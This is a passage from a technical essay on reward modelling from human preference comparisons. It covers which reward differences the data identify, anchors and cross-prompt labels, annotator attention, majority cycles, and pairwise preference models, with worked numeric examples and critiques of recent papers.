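r(x) − r(y) = log(P(x ≻ y) / P(y ≻ x)).

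These differences add up along chains of comparisons, so win rates can restrict the ranking of pairs that the order theorems leave open.

### One free constant per component

Suppose the model fits a separate reward to each outcome, without using its features, and we know the exact win probability of each compared pair. The comparison graph has an edge between every two outcomes that annotators compared. Its connected components are the largest groups in which a path of edges joins any two members. Adding the log odds along a path gives the reward difference between its ends. Adding a constant to every reward in one component doesn't change the predicted win probability of any compared pair, so the data leave one free constant per component.

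In the six-outcome example, suppose 60 annotators judge each of the four pairs. Of these, 36 prefer a to b, 45 prefer b to c, 48 prefer p to q, and 40 prefer q to r. If we set the scores of c and r to 0, a scores 1.50, b scores 1.10, p scores 2.08, and q scores 0.69. The table shows the effect of adding a constant t to all three program scores.

| t | Scores of p, q and r | Ranking | Training loss |
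|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.92, −2.31, −3.00 | a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ p ≻ q ≻ r | 0.593 |
| −0.8 | 1.28, −0.11, −0.80 | a ≻ p ≻ b ≻ c ≻ q ≻ r | 0.593 |
| 0.2 | 2.28, 0.89, 0.20 | p ≻ a ≻ b ≻ q ≻ r ≻ c | 0.593 |
| 3 | 5.08, 3.69, 3.00 | p ≻ q ≻ r ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c | 0.593 |

As t increases, the ranking passes through ten of the 20 strict orderings that fit the annotators' majorities. No value of t produces the other ten. For example, p and q can't both lie between a and b, because p and q are 1.39 apart and a and b are only 0.41 apart.

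One win rate between a summary and a program would determine t and rank all nine open pairs. If annotators split evenly between b and q, then t is 0.41 and the ranking is p ≻ a ≻ b ∼ q ≻ r ≻ c. The judgment b ≻ q, without a win rate, settled only four of the nine. The additional rankings depend on the assumption that both tasks share one log-odds scale.

If all its responses are distinct, HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 components, one for each compared pair. Connecting them would take 40,475 win rates between responses to different prompts, and estimating each one would take several judgments.

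### When the best-fitting scores are infinite

With a finite number of judgments, even the score differences within a component may have no finite estimate. We can draw an arrow from x to y whenever someone chose x over y. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the scores that minimize the loss are finite and unique, apart from a constant added to all of them, exactly when a path of arrows leads from every outcome to every other.

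Suppose Ford's condition fails, so that the members of some group never lost to an outcome outside it. Raising all the group's scores by the same amount then never increases the loss. If a member of the group beat an outsider, the loss keeps falling as the scores rise, so no finite scores minimise it. If nobody compared the group with the outsiders, the loss stays constant and the minimum is not unique. When Ford's condition holds, letting any score difference grow without limit puts some recorded loser ever further above the outcome it lost to, and the loss goes to infinity. Finite scores therefore minimise the loss, and their differences are unique because the loss is strictly convex in them.

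In the example, every pair has some votes in each direction, so the differences within each task have finite estimates. But consistent strict judgments never have finite best-fitting scores, because strict judgments have a completion only if they contain no cycle, and Ford's condition requires every outcome to be on one. In a dataset with one label per pair, minimising the loss would drive every difference to infinity. Developers prevent this by stopping training early or penalising large scores, and the sizes of the differences then depend on those choices.

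The same choices set the free constants. Each training step on a comparison raises the winner's score by as much as it lowers the loser's, so the average score of a component stays at its initial value. Adding a slight penalty on squared scores instead moves every component's average to zero. In the six-outcome example, zero averages give the order p ≻ a ≻ b ≻ q ≻ c ≻ r.

In a dataset with two responses per prompt, the penalty gives every chosen response a positive score and every rejected one a negative score. The model therefore ranks every chosen response above every rejected one, even across prompts. This treats the labels as absolute grades, but annotators in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* sometimes contradicted that ranking.

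Centring scores is a common convention. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) estimates language models' utilities separately in each domain and sets each domain's mean to zero. If two outcomes from different domains both have a utility of 1, this means only that each lies one unit above its own domain's average.

### What shared features determine

Reward models compute scores from features, which can relate outcomes that no path of comparisons connects. Take a linear reward with weights w and fixed features, and let dᵢ again be the feature difference in the i-th comparison. The win probabilities determine each product w·dᵢ. An uncompared pair with feature difference d falls into one of two cases.

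If d = c₁d₁ + … + cₙdₙ for some numbers cᵢ, then w·d = c₁(w·d₁) + … + cₙ(w·dₙ), so the data determine the reward difference w·d. These combinations form the span of the compared differences. For deterministic judgments, the coefficients had to be non-negative because the judgments gave only the sign of each w·dᵢ.

If d lies outside the span of the dᵢ, some vector v is perpendicular to every dᵢ but not to d. Replacing w with w + tv adds t(v·d) to the reward difference for d without changing the predicted win probability for any compared pair. That reward difference can therefore take any value, depending on t.

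For example, let the first feature measure clarity and let the second be 1 for programs and 0 for summaries. Two summaries have clarity 4 and 2, and two programs have clarity 3 and 1. In both tasks the clearer response wins 75 percent of the time. Both compared differences equal (2, 0), so the weight on clarity is log(3)/2, or about 0.55. The clearer summary differs from the clearer program by (1, −1), which lies outside the span of the compared differences. The summary's score minus the program's is 0.55 − w₂, where w₂ is the weight on the second feature, and no comparison affects w₂.

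Gradient descent changes w only by adding multiples of the dᵢ, so w₂ keeps its initial value. Starting from w₂ = 0, the model predicts that the summary would win 63 percent of the time. Starting from w₂ = 1, it predicts 39 percent. A penalty on large weights would move w₂ to zero, which has the same effect as deleting the feature, so the model would compare a summary with a program on clarity alone.

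*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) applies the same idea to nonlinear models. It replaces each feature difference with the gradient of the predicted reward difference with respect to the model's parameters. The gradients for all possible pairs of responses to the same prompt span what the paper calls the identifiable subspace. Parameter changes outside this subspace have no first-order effect on any comparison within a prompt.

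One of Han and colleagues' simulations has features for the prompt, features for the response and products of the two. The prompt features are the same for both responses, so they cancel in every comparison and the labels provide no information about their weights. In a nonlinear model, several sets of parameters may also fit the data equally well. Han and colleagues note that the set training reaches can then depend on the initialisation, but their theory assumes this does not happen.

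They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO still implies a reward for each outcome x,

β log(π(x) / π₀(x)),

where π₀(x) and π(x) are the probabilities that the model gives that response to its prompt before and after training, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. This formula omits a constant for each prompt, which cancels when we compare two responses to that prompt.

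The omission sets the free constants by convention. For every prompt, the probabilities sum to one before and after training, so the average of exp(reward/β), weighted by π₀, is always 1. If all the responses to a prompt are equally good, the optimal model keeps its original probabilities and every response has an implied reward of 0, whether they are all excellent or all terrible. The constants don't affect how the model answers a given prompt, but a developer who used these rewards to filter a pool of responses to many prompts would be relying on the constants.

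### Choosing which pairs to label

Even when the comparisons determine a difference, the estimate may be imprecise. In the six-outcome example, the estimated log odds between a and b have a standard error of 0.26. The estimate for a and c combines the errors of two comparisons, so its standard error is 0.40. Using the same 120 judgments to compare a and c directly would reduce this to about 0.24, assuming the model holds, but would provide no information about b.

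Han and colleagues turn this trade-off into a rule for choosing pairs. Let gₑ be the gradient vector for a pair e, and let Σ be the average of gₑgₑᵀ over the pairs that a developer plans to label. Directions in which Σ is small are those that the labels measure badly. Another matrix, I, records how strongly a change in each direction would alter the language model's responses. Han and colleagues prove that after n labels, the trained model's shortfall from the best possible one is roughly proportional to

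trace(I Σ⁺) / n,

where Σ⁺ inverts Σ on the directions it covers. They give upper and lower bounds of this form, with different constants. The best set of pairs minimises the trace. Computing it exactly would require the optimal model, so they substitute the model as it stands before training.

In their simulations, this substitute does almost as well as the exact rule. Choosing responses in proportion to the model's own probabilities does badly because it concentrates the labels on a few likely responses. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on half or 60 percent of a dataset of 160,800 comparisons. GPT-4.1, as the judge, preferred the responses of models trained on the selected pairs more often than those of models trained on arbitrary pairs. The two responses in each candidate pair answer the same prompt, so better selection makes the estimated reward differences within prompts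 more precise but leaves the constants between prompts undetermined.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

A direct remedy is to ask annotators to compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that this would also make the labels more accurate. They assume that annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is larger, and they prove that this difference is larger on average between responses to different prompts than between responses to the same prompt. Their proof that accuracy improves also requires conditions on the shape of the reward distribution and on how accuracy rises with the difference.

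They calculate how large the effect can be when rewards are normally distributed. If rewards within a prompt have variance 1, annotators following the Bradley–Terry model label about 67.5 percent of pairs correctly. If the average reward also varies between prompts with variance 3, the rewards of two responses to random prompts behave like draws from a distribution with variance 4, and the accuracy rises to about 77.8 percent.

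Larger differences in reward are harder to measure precisely. With a hundred judgments, the standard error of the estimated log odds is about 0.23 if the better response wins 75 percent of the time, but about 1 if it wins 99 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues' error bound for rewards also grows as win probabilities approach 0 or 1, so they conclude that compared responses should be fairly close in reward. The pairs that annotators label most reliably are therefore not the best ones for estimating the constant between two prompts.

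Experiments with six language models and two datasets compared reward models by having each choose the best of 500 responses to each new prompt. The main experiment used 40,000 labelled pairs for training. Reward models trained on random cross-prompt pairs chose better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was large when the two responses to each training prompt were of similar quality, and smaller when they were the best and worst of ten.

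The experiment supports using cross-prompt labels as training data, but it measured only choices among responses to the same prompt. If each response still appears in only one comparison, changing partners leaves the comparison graph with as many separate pairs as before, so any improvement must come through the shared features.

Sun and colleagues also simulated the annotators with an existing reward model, which scores responses to all prompts on one scale. The simulated annotators' mistakes depended only on the difference in score. People may find it much harder to compare a summary with a program than to compare two summaries, even when the difference in value is the same.

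### Anchors

Another way to put prompts on a common scale is to judge single responses against a fixed standard. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use two such standards, or anchors. Their reward model gives each response a mean reward r(x) and a standard deviation s(x), which represents disagreement among annotators. The probability that x beats y is

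Φ((r(x) − r(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Comparisons alone leave this model with more freedom than the Bradley–Terry model, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number also changes nothing.

Now suppose we know the probabilities that a response's value exceeds two thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers with Φ(z₁) and Φ(z₂) equal to those probabilities. Then

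s(x) = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r(x) = τ₁ + s(x)z₁.

For example, if a response exceeds −1 with probability 84 percent and 1 with probability 50 percent, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, which gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 2. The same thresholds apply to every prompt, so the anchors also fix the constants between prompts. The Bradley–Terry model has noise of a fixed size, so one threshold would be enough there.

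Fang and colleagues report better reward models on four datasets whose annotators disagreed. They took the anchor labels from the scores of other reward models or of language models acting as judges, because preference datasets rarely include anchor ratings. If a reward model learned only from comparisons within prompts, its scores for each prompt can include an arbitrary constant, and anchors taken from those scores would include it too. Human ratings against a fixed standard would supply new evidence, as long as annotators apply the standard the same way to a summary and a program.

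### Trade-offs between prompts

Fixing the constants does not determine which of two language models is better. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum's *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B writes slightly better answers to two others. B wins on two of the three prompts, but if the correction is worth 100 and each of B's improvements is worth 0.2, A is better by 99.6 overall.

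Both models answer every prompt, so adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes both totals equally and doesn't affect which is higher. That depends on the sizes of the reward differences between responses to the same prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only which response won on each prompt can select the best available model for every possible combination of developer preferences and available models.

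Even a complete ranking of responses across prompts would not be enough to determine which model is better. Two sets of values can rank the responses the same way but the models differently, as in the earlier example of squared rewards.

The Bradley–Terry model ranks pairs nobody compared by inferring the size of each improvement from win rates. Whitfill and Slocum object that win rates can misrepresent importance. Nearly everyone prefers text without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The two win rates are about the same, so the model treats the two improvements as about equally large. Most datasets also record only one comparison of each pair, which isn't enough to estimate a win rate.

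Their alternative is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and to fit reward differences to those amounts. Their proof shows that, with enough data, this selects the best model if the amounts measure utility accurately. The method doesn't determine the constant added to each prompt's rewards, which doesn't matter for choosing between models but does matter for filtering a pool of responses.

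Five annotators stated amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, which took them roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing a winner. On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56 percent less squared error than one trained on choices alone. This doesn't establish that the amounts measure importance, because training on them should give the model that advantage if they follow any learnable pattern. The payments were also hypothetical.

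*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) infers preference strength from data that annotation already produces, such as response times. People usually decide faster when their preference is stronger. If someone strongly prefers A to C and only slightly prefers A to B, then B must be better than C, even though nobody compared them. In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched a standard Bradley–Terry model while using 61 to 83 percent of the data.

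Annotators differ in speed, and some tasks take longer to read, so Kaufmann and colleagues rank comparisons by strength only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one annotator. This makes the rankings more reliable. But if summaries and programs are in separate groups, response times can't be used to tell whether an improvement to a summary matters more than an improvement to a program, which is needed for trade-offs between the two tasks.

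### When labels also reflect attention

These win-rate methods all assume that annotators notice differences in proportion to their value. This assumption can fail simply because some annotators are more reliable than others. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give each annotator a reliability m between −1 and 1, so that the log odds of choosing x over y are m(r(x) − r(y)). Doubling every reward and halving every reliability changes no prediction, so they fix the scale by convention. Reversing the signs of all the rewards and reliabilities also changes no prediction, so choosing between a ranking and its reverse requires a further assumption, such as that most annotators are not adversaries.

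*Attention Limited Reward Learning* lets attention vary from one comparison to the next. It writes the log odds as

h + m(r(x) − r(y)),

where m ≥ 0 measures how much attention the comparison receives and h is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first or the more fluent response. Both can differ for every pair. Given any win probabilities and any rewards whatsoever, setting h to the log odds minus m(r(x) − r(y)) makes the rewards fit perfectly. In the six-outcome example, the rewards 1, 2 and 3 for a, b and c reverse the annotators' order. With m = 1, a default of 1.41 in favour of a still produces the observed 60 percent for a over b.

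If all the defaults are zero, the rewards must rank each compared pair as the majority did, but the differences between them can be any size. The 60 percent for a over b could reflect a small difference that annotators saw clearly or a large one that they mostly missed. All 20 strict orderings of the example become possible again, including the ten that the Bradley–Terry model excluded. An even split between b and q no longer links the rewards of the two tasks, because b and q might be tied or annotators might have paid no attention.

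Unequal attention can mislead a reward model even when annotators have compared every pair and every majority is right. Suppose that A, B and C have true rewards 2, 1 and 0. Annotators choose A over B and A over C 60 percent of the time, because they often miss what makes A better. They see the difference between B and C clearly and choose B 88 percent of the time. With equal numbers of judgments for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model ranks B first because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. More judgments of the same kind would make the scores more precise but would not correct the ranking.

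No single set of scores reproduces those three win rates, so a poor fit could reveal the problem. A default that favours one style everywhere is harder to detect, because if every concise response gets the same bonus, the Bradley–Terry model fits the data perfectly and includes the bonus in the reward.

Separating value from attention requires evidence beyond the choices. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* analyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew every true difference. The same difference affected some participants' choices six times as strongly as others'. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference, but the average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences.

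Annotation platforms could easily record response times, but judging long answers is very different from judging the angle of a bar. An annotator who chooses quickly between two long answers might have a strong preference or might have stopped reading.

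## What a learned representation merges and what it exposes

A reward model computes r(x) = g(φ(x)), where the head g turns the feature vector φ(x) into a number. Two outcomes with the same features therefore get the same reward, whatever g is. If φ recorded only the length of a text, all texts of the same length would tie. Every order the reward model can produce contains these ties, even though nobody reported them, and they may conflict with the comparisons people did report.

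### When merged outcomes create a cycle

Suppose φ counts lines, and the six outcomes in the example have these lengths:

| Summary | Lines | Program | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | p | 6 |
| b | 6 | q | 4 |
| c | 9 | r | 2 |

The annotator prefers shorter summaries and longer programs. To reproduce a ≻ b, g must give 4 lines a higher value than 6 lines, and to reproduce p ≻ q it must do the opposite. The ties from φ close a cycle,

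a ≻ b ∼ p ≻ q ∼ a,

although the judgments themselves contain none. Either tie alone would have been harmless.

A completion is compatible with φ if it ties all outcomes that have the same features. On a finite set, a compatible completion exists if and only if the observed relation is still Suzumura consistent after we add the ties from φ. Strict comparisons in the original data remain strict, so if φ merges x and y but an annotator reported x ≻ y, then x ≻ y ∼ x is a forbidden cycle.

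The condition is necessary because a compatible completion would contain every step of such a cycle. To show that it is sufficient, we add arrows in both directions between outcomes with the same features, then run the component test for finite data. Outcomes with the same features then share a component, and the condition ensures that no strict comparison lies within a component. Sorting the components gives a compatible completion. Numbering them from the bottom up gives a suitable g, where g(φ(x)) is the number of x's component.

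Merging can also settle pairs that nobody compared. If φ merges only b and q, every compatible completion has a ≻ b ∼ q ≻ r and p ≻ q ∼ b ≻ c. This settles seven of the nine open pairs and leaves only a against p and c against r open. The comparisons provide no evidence for these seven rankings. A further feature that separates summaries from programs would open all seven pairs again.

Exact merging is probably rare in reward models built on language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, for almost all parameter settings, different input texts have different internal states at the last token. An unrestricted head g could therefore reproduce any completion on a finite set of texts. But the usual head is linear, so strict comparisons must also pass the cone test. A head that changes slowly also gives nearly equal rewards to texts with nearly equal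 features.

### How consistent annotators produce a cycle

The data can also contain a cycle before φ merges anything. Suppose one annotator reports a ≻ b ≻ c, a second b ≻ c ≻ a, and a third c ≻ a ≻ b. Each ranking is complete and consistent, but two of the three annotators prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Social choice theorists call this cycle in the majority preferences a Condorcet cycle.

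Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, define a reward as capturing pooled preferences if r(x) > r(y) whenever more than half of the annotators prefer x to y. They prove that, if no pair is evenly split, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. For a finite set, this result is Suzumura's theorem applied to the majority relation.

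They also show that checking for cycles of three is enough. Take a longer cycle x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ x₃ ≻ … ≻ x₁. If the majority prefers x₃ to x₁, these three form a cycle. If it prefers x₁ to x₃, dropping x₂ leaves a shorter cycle. The argument requires a majority preference for every pair, so a dataset with missing comparisons can contain a cycle of four and none of three.

Cycles become likely as the number of responses grows. Liu and colleagues first assume that each of m ≥ 3 annotators draws a ranking of n responses uniformly at random. The probability of a cycle is then at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂.

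With three annotators, three responses form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or one in 18. If we divide n responses into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the probability that none contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). The probability of a cycle is therefore at least 43 percent for 30 responses and at least 99.6 percent for 300.

Adding annotators has a much smaller effect. For three responses, the probability of a cycle rises from 5.6 percent with three annotators to a limit of about 8.8 percent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites Liu and colleagues for the claim that cycles become certain as the pool of annotators grows, but their theorem is about a growing number of responses.

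Liu and colleagues extend the result to responses with unequal weights. Each response x has a weight λ(x) between two fixed positive bounds. An annotator builds a ranking from the top, each time choosing one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. The exponential bound still holds, with constants that depend on m and on the bounds on the weights.

In this model, a single annotator prefers x to y with probability λ(x)/(λ(x) + λ(y)), where λ is a response's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with reward r = log λ, so some reward fits the whole population perfectly. If the responses stay the same and their weights differ, a larger panel makes the majorities more likely to follow the weights, and the cycles disappear. Liu and colleagues' theorem supports the conclusion that when a small panel ranks many responses, its majorities will almost certainly contain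 a cycle. This is narrower than their own conclusion that human preferences are very unlikely to fit a reward model.

HelpSteer3-Preference has only two responses per prompt, so no such cycle can form within a prompt. Cycles could form if annotators compared more responses to each prompt, or compared responses across prompts.

### Embedding loss and agreement cost

Liu and colleagues treat the responses as a fixed list. Dong and colleagues ask what happens when a reward model can distinguish the responses only through φ. They assume that each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with personal utilities. Let P(x, y) be the pooled probability that a random annotator prefers x to y, and let P_φ(x, y) be its average over all pairs with the same features as x and y. For two probabilities s and t, write

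KL(s ‖ t) = s log(s/t) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − t)),

which is zero when s = t and positive otherwise. The excess loss of a reward r is its expected training loss minus the loss of a model that predicts every P(x, y) exactly. Dong and colleagues prove that it equals

E[KL(P ‖ P_φ)] + E[KL(P_φ ‖ σ(r(x) − r(y)))],

where E averages over random pairs of responses to the same prompt. They call the first term the embedding loss and the second the agreement cost.

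The split comes from rewriting the excess loss, which is the average of KL(P ‖ σ(r(x) − r(y))). Inserting P_φ into the logarithms separates KL(P ‖ P_φ) from a remainder that depends on P and the model's prediction. The prediction is the same for all pairs with the same features, so averaging the remainder over those pairs replaces P with P_φ and gives the second term.

Their example has three responses A, B and C with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with pooled probability 2/3. If φ keeps only the first feature, A and C must have the same reward, so the model predicts an even split between them, although C wins two thirds of the time. If φ keeps both features, all three can have different rewards. But the reward differences around the cycle sum to zero for any r, while the log odds sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

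This sum of log odds also gives a lower bound on the agreement cost. Let C_φ be the sum around three random responses, calculated from P_φ. On each pair, the reward difference misses the log odds by some error. The reward differences cancel around the cycle, so the three errors sum to C_φ and their squares sum to at least C_φ²/3. Near its minimum, the KL term grows with the square of the error, at a rate that depends on how far the probabilities stay from 0 and 1. Averaging over triples gives

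agreement cost ≥ E[κ C_φ²] / 18,

where κ is the smallest value of P_φ(1 − P_φ) among the three pairs. In the example the bound is 0.012, and the actual cost is 0.038. (Both figures allow a random pair or triple to contain the same response more than once.)

The sum can differ from zero without a Condorcet cycle. In the earlier example of unequal attention, A beats B 60 percent of the time, A beats C 60 percent of the time, and B beats C 88 percent of the time. These majorities give the consistent order A, B, C, but the log odds around the three pairs sum to 1.99. Agreement cost therefore measures departures from the Bradley–Terry formula, whereas Liu and colleagues ask only whether some reward gets the order right.

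Dong and colleagues then consider representations of increasing dimension, where each φ separates every pair that the previous one did. The mean squared gap between P and P_φ cannot rise as φ becomes finer. If annotators' utilities change gradually with the text, the gap is small for any φ that merges only similar texts. But a finer φ can reveal cycles that merging had averaged away. They therefore conclude that both the smallest and the largest representations can be suboptimal, and that the best dimension depends on the dataset.

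### Whether a finer representation makes the best fit worse

If g is unrestricted and the fine features determine the coarse ones, making φ finer cannot raise the best achievable expected loss, because any reward that is a function of the coarse features is also a function of the fine ones. Any rise in the smallest agreement cost must therefore come with at least as large a fall in embedding loss.

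The three-response example illustrates this. By symmetry, the best reward under either representation is constant, which gives a loss of log 2. Averaged over the three pairs, the excess loss is as follows:

| Features in φ | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The second feature moves the whole excess from one column to the other without changing the total.

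The lower bound applies only to rewards that, for every pair, predict a result no more lopsided than P_φ. If P_φ is 60 percent, the prediction must lie between 40 and 60 percent. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild because any reward that matches the log odds satisfies it. But when the log odds around a cycle don't sum to zero, no reward matches them, and the best-fitting one may violate the condition. In the attention example, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores give A a 73 percent chance of being preferred to C, which is outside the permitted range.

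This restriction alone can create an intermediate optimum. Suppose 20 annotators have firm opinions about A, B and C. Nine report A ≻ C ≻ B, nine report B ≻ A ≻ C, one reports C ≻ A ≻ B, and one reports B ≻ C ≻ A. They split evenly between A and B and between B and C, but 18 prefer A to C. The next table shows the smallest excess loss under three representations.

| φ merges | With the restriction | With any g |
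|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| B and C | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Nothing | 0.123 | 0.049 |

When φ separates all three responses, the two even splits force A ∼ B and B ∼ C under the restriction, so A must tie with C despite the 18 votes for A over C. Without the restriction, rewards of about 0.58 for A, 0 for B and −0.58 for C fit the votes better than either coarser representation allows.

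The lower bound on total loss does not show that an intermediate φ is optimal either. Let e be the mean squared gap between P and P_φ. The inequalities of Dong and colleagues combine to give a bound of the form K − Me, where K does not depend on φ and M is at least 22. This bound rises steadily as e falls, so it is lowest for the coarsest φ, where it may be negative. The loss itself could still fall as the bound rises.

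Dong and colleagues report intermediate optima in their experiments. In the synthetic data, several types of annotator share a common ranking but also have preferences that form cycles when pooled. Each item has a binary code, and φ keeps the first d bits. The real data are Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot dialogues). For these, they compute features with pretrained sentence encoders. They fit one free score to each group of items that φ merges.

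As the dimension increases, embedding loss falls and agreement cost rises on all four datasets. Their total is often lowest at an intermediate dimension. Dong and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't give numbers for the size of the effect.

If each finer grouping subdivides the previous one, an exact fit could not produce such a minimum. The head is unrestricted because each group has a free score. Overfitting is not the cause, because the loss on the real datasets is measured on the same data used for fitting. Noise in the vote shares can add to the agreement cost, but it can't make the best fit to those shares worse as groups split. Restricting the fit to the restricted class would explain the minimum, but the paper describes an ordinary gradient-descent fit.

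Incomplete optimisation is a more likely cause, since a finer φ has more scores to fit and the step size shrinks during training. Or the fitting procedure may weight pairs differently from the evaluation.

The curves for DPO have a simpler explanation. The language model stays fixed, and its implied rewards are averaged within each group, with no step that finds the best reward for each φ. A coarse φ averages out the language model's errors, which reappear as φ gets finer.

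With finite data, a richer representation can do worse on new comparisons, even when annotators agree perfectly. With N comparisons, each additional free score adds roughly 1/(2N) to the expected loss on new data. In the example with 20 annotators, separating B from C reduces the lowest achievable loss by 0.019, so it becomes worthwhile after a few dozen comparisons. A reward model with thousands of features and few comparisons per feature may never reach that point without regularisation.

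A limited head can also fit preferences worse when its features are replaced with more informative ones. Suppose a single feature equals 1 for responses that are accurate and long or wrong and short, and 0 otherwise. A linear reward on that feature fits the earlier annotator who wants accurate answers long and wrong answers short. Replacing it with separate features for accuracy and length gives φ more information, but no linear reward on those two features fits that annotator. Keeping the old feature alongside the new ones avoids this problem, because a linear head can give the new ones zero weight.

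Dong and colleagues also argue that joint training of φ and g may not find the best representation. In their model, each round fits φ and r to the current distribution of responses, then multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(βr(x)). This can raise or lower both the embedding error and the frequency of cycles, depending on which responses have high rewards. The process can stop only when all remaining responses have the same reward. In a simulation that started from a constant φ, the total excess loss rose over ten rounds.

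The argument depends on the distribution of responses changing. Ordinary reward model training keeps the comparisons fixed, so this reweighting does not occur. Equal rewards at the end may also be a sign of success, since there is nothing left to rank once only the best responses remain. If A keeps a one-point lead over B and β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of A against B by about 2.7, so after five rounds the odds are about 148 times what they were at the start.

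### Linear rewards that override fewer majorities

When no reward function fits every majority preference, a developer can still choose which majorities to override. Social choice theory offers two natural requirements. Pareto optimality requires r(x) > r(y) whenever every annotator prefers x to y. Pairwise majority consistency requires r(x) > r(y) whenever a majority prefers x to y, provided that the majority preferences form no cycle.

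Luise Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss can violate both Pareto optimality and majority consistency. When Pareto optimality fails, the fitted reward may rank y above x even though everyone prefers x. Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy (2026) found that polynomial rewards of bounded degree have the same problem, and that suitably balanced comparisons restore Pareto optimality but not majority consistency.

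Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add an individual correction ε(x) to each outcome's linear reward:

r(x) = w·φ(x) + ε(x).

To break any cycles among the majorities, the procedure first ranks the outcomes by how many others beat each one, then drops every majority that contradicts this ranking. It never drops a unanimous preference, because if everyone prefers x to y, then x beats y and every outcome that y beats, so x has fewer defeats. A linear program then finds the smallest total correction that satisfies all the remaining comparisons by a fixed margin.

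Corrections make any order possible, so the requirements are easy to satisfy. But a new response has no correction, so a developer can score it only with the learned weights w. Minimizing the total correction doesn't always give the best w. Suppose four outcomes have a single feature with values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and the only annotator ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. Minimizing the total correction gives a negative weight, which reverses four of the six comparisons, although a positive weight would reverse only two.

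Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each comparison that the linear part fails to satisfy by the margin. In the example, the penalty makes the weight positive but raises the total correction from 3.03 to 4.95.

The method was tested on a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. The next table shows the percentage of comparisons that the linear part reversed, using 500 questions. The first figure in each cell is for the penalised program and the second is for a linear Bradley–Terry reward.

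| Features | All comparisons | Unanimous | Other majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.5 / 25.7 | 9.3 / 8.3 | 28.2 / 31.4 |
| 500 | 13.3 / 20.5 | 5.1 / 3.3 | 16.1 / 26.4 |
| 768 | 1.4 / 17.5 | 0.4 / 2.2 | 1.7 / 22.7 |

The advantage is large only with 768 features, and with fewer features Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues measured violations on the same comparisons they used for fitting, with 768 weights for 2,000 statements, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new questions. They also limited the Bradley–Terry optimiser to 100 iterations and each weight to between −1 and 1, which may have weakened the baseline. Every comparison was between statements on the same question, so the features determine the free constants between questions, as they do in Bradley–Terry.

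### Preference models without a single score

A model that scores pairs directly can represent a cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a general preference model, which gives each response x a vector v(x) and sets

s(x, y) = v(x)ᵀ R v(y), with P(x ≻ y) = σ(s(x, y)).

The matrix R is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it changes its sign. Therefore s(x, y) = −s(y, x), so the two win probabilities sum to one.

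*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds R from two-by-two blocks and uses vectors of length one. With a single block, s(x, y) is the sine of the angle from v(y) to v(x). Three vectors 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability σ(0.87), or about 70 percent. Shortening the vectors by about a tenth lowers this probability to 2/3, as in the three-response example.

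*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that such vectors can reproduce any table of pairwise scores for k responses if they have 2k coordinates. An unrestricted pairwise model built on φ can therefore predict P_φ exactly. This removes the agreement cost but not the embedding loss, because the model still assigns two responses with the same features the same win rates against every other response.

This flexibility makes it harder to infer anything about uncompared pairs. In a pairwise model with enough coordinates, the win rates for a over b and b over c don't constrain the win rate for a over c, so log odds no longer add up along chains. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, restore some structure by assuming that a skew-symmetric matrix of low or approximately low rank determines the win probabilities. They report better results than Bradley–Terry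 in simulations and on real data. Predictions for missing pairs then depend on the rank assumption rather than on transitivity.

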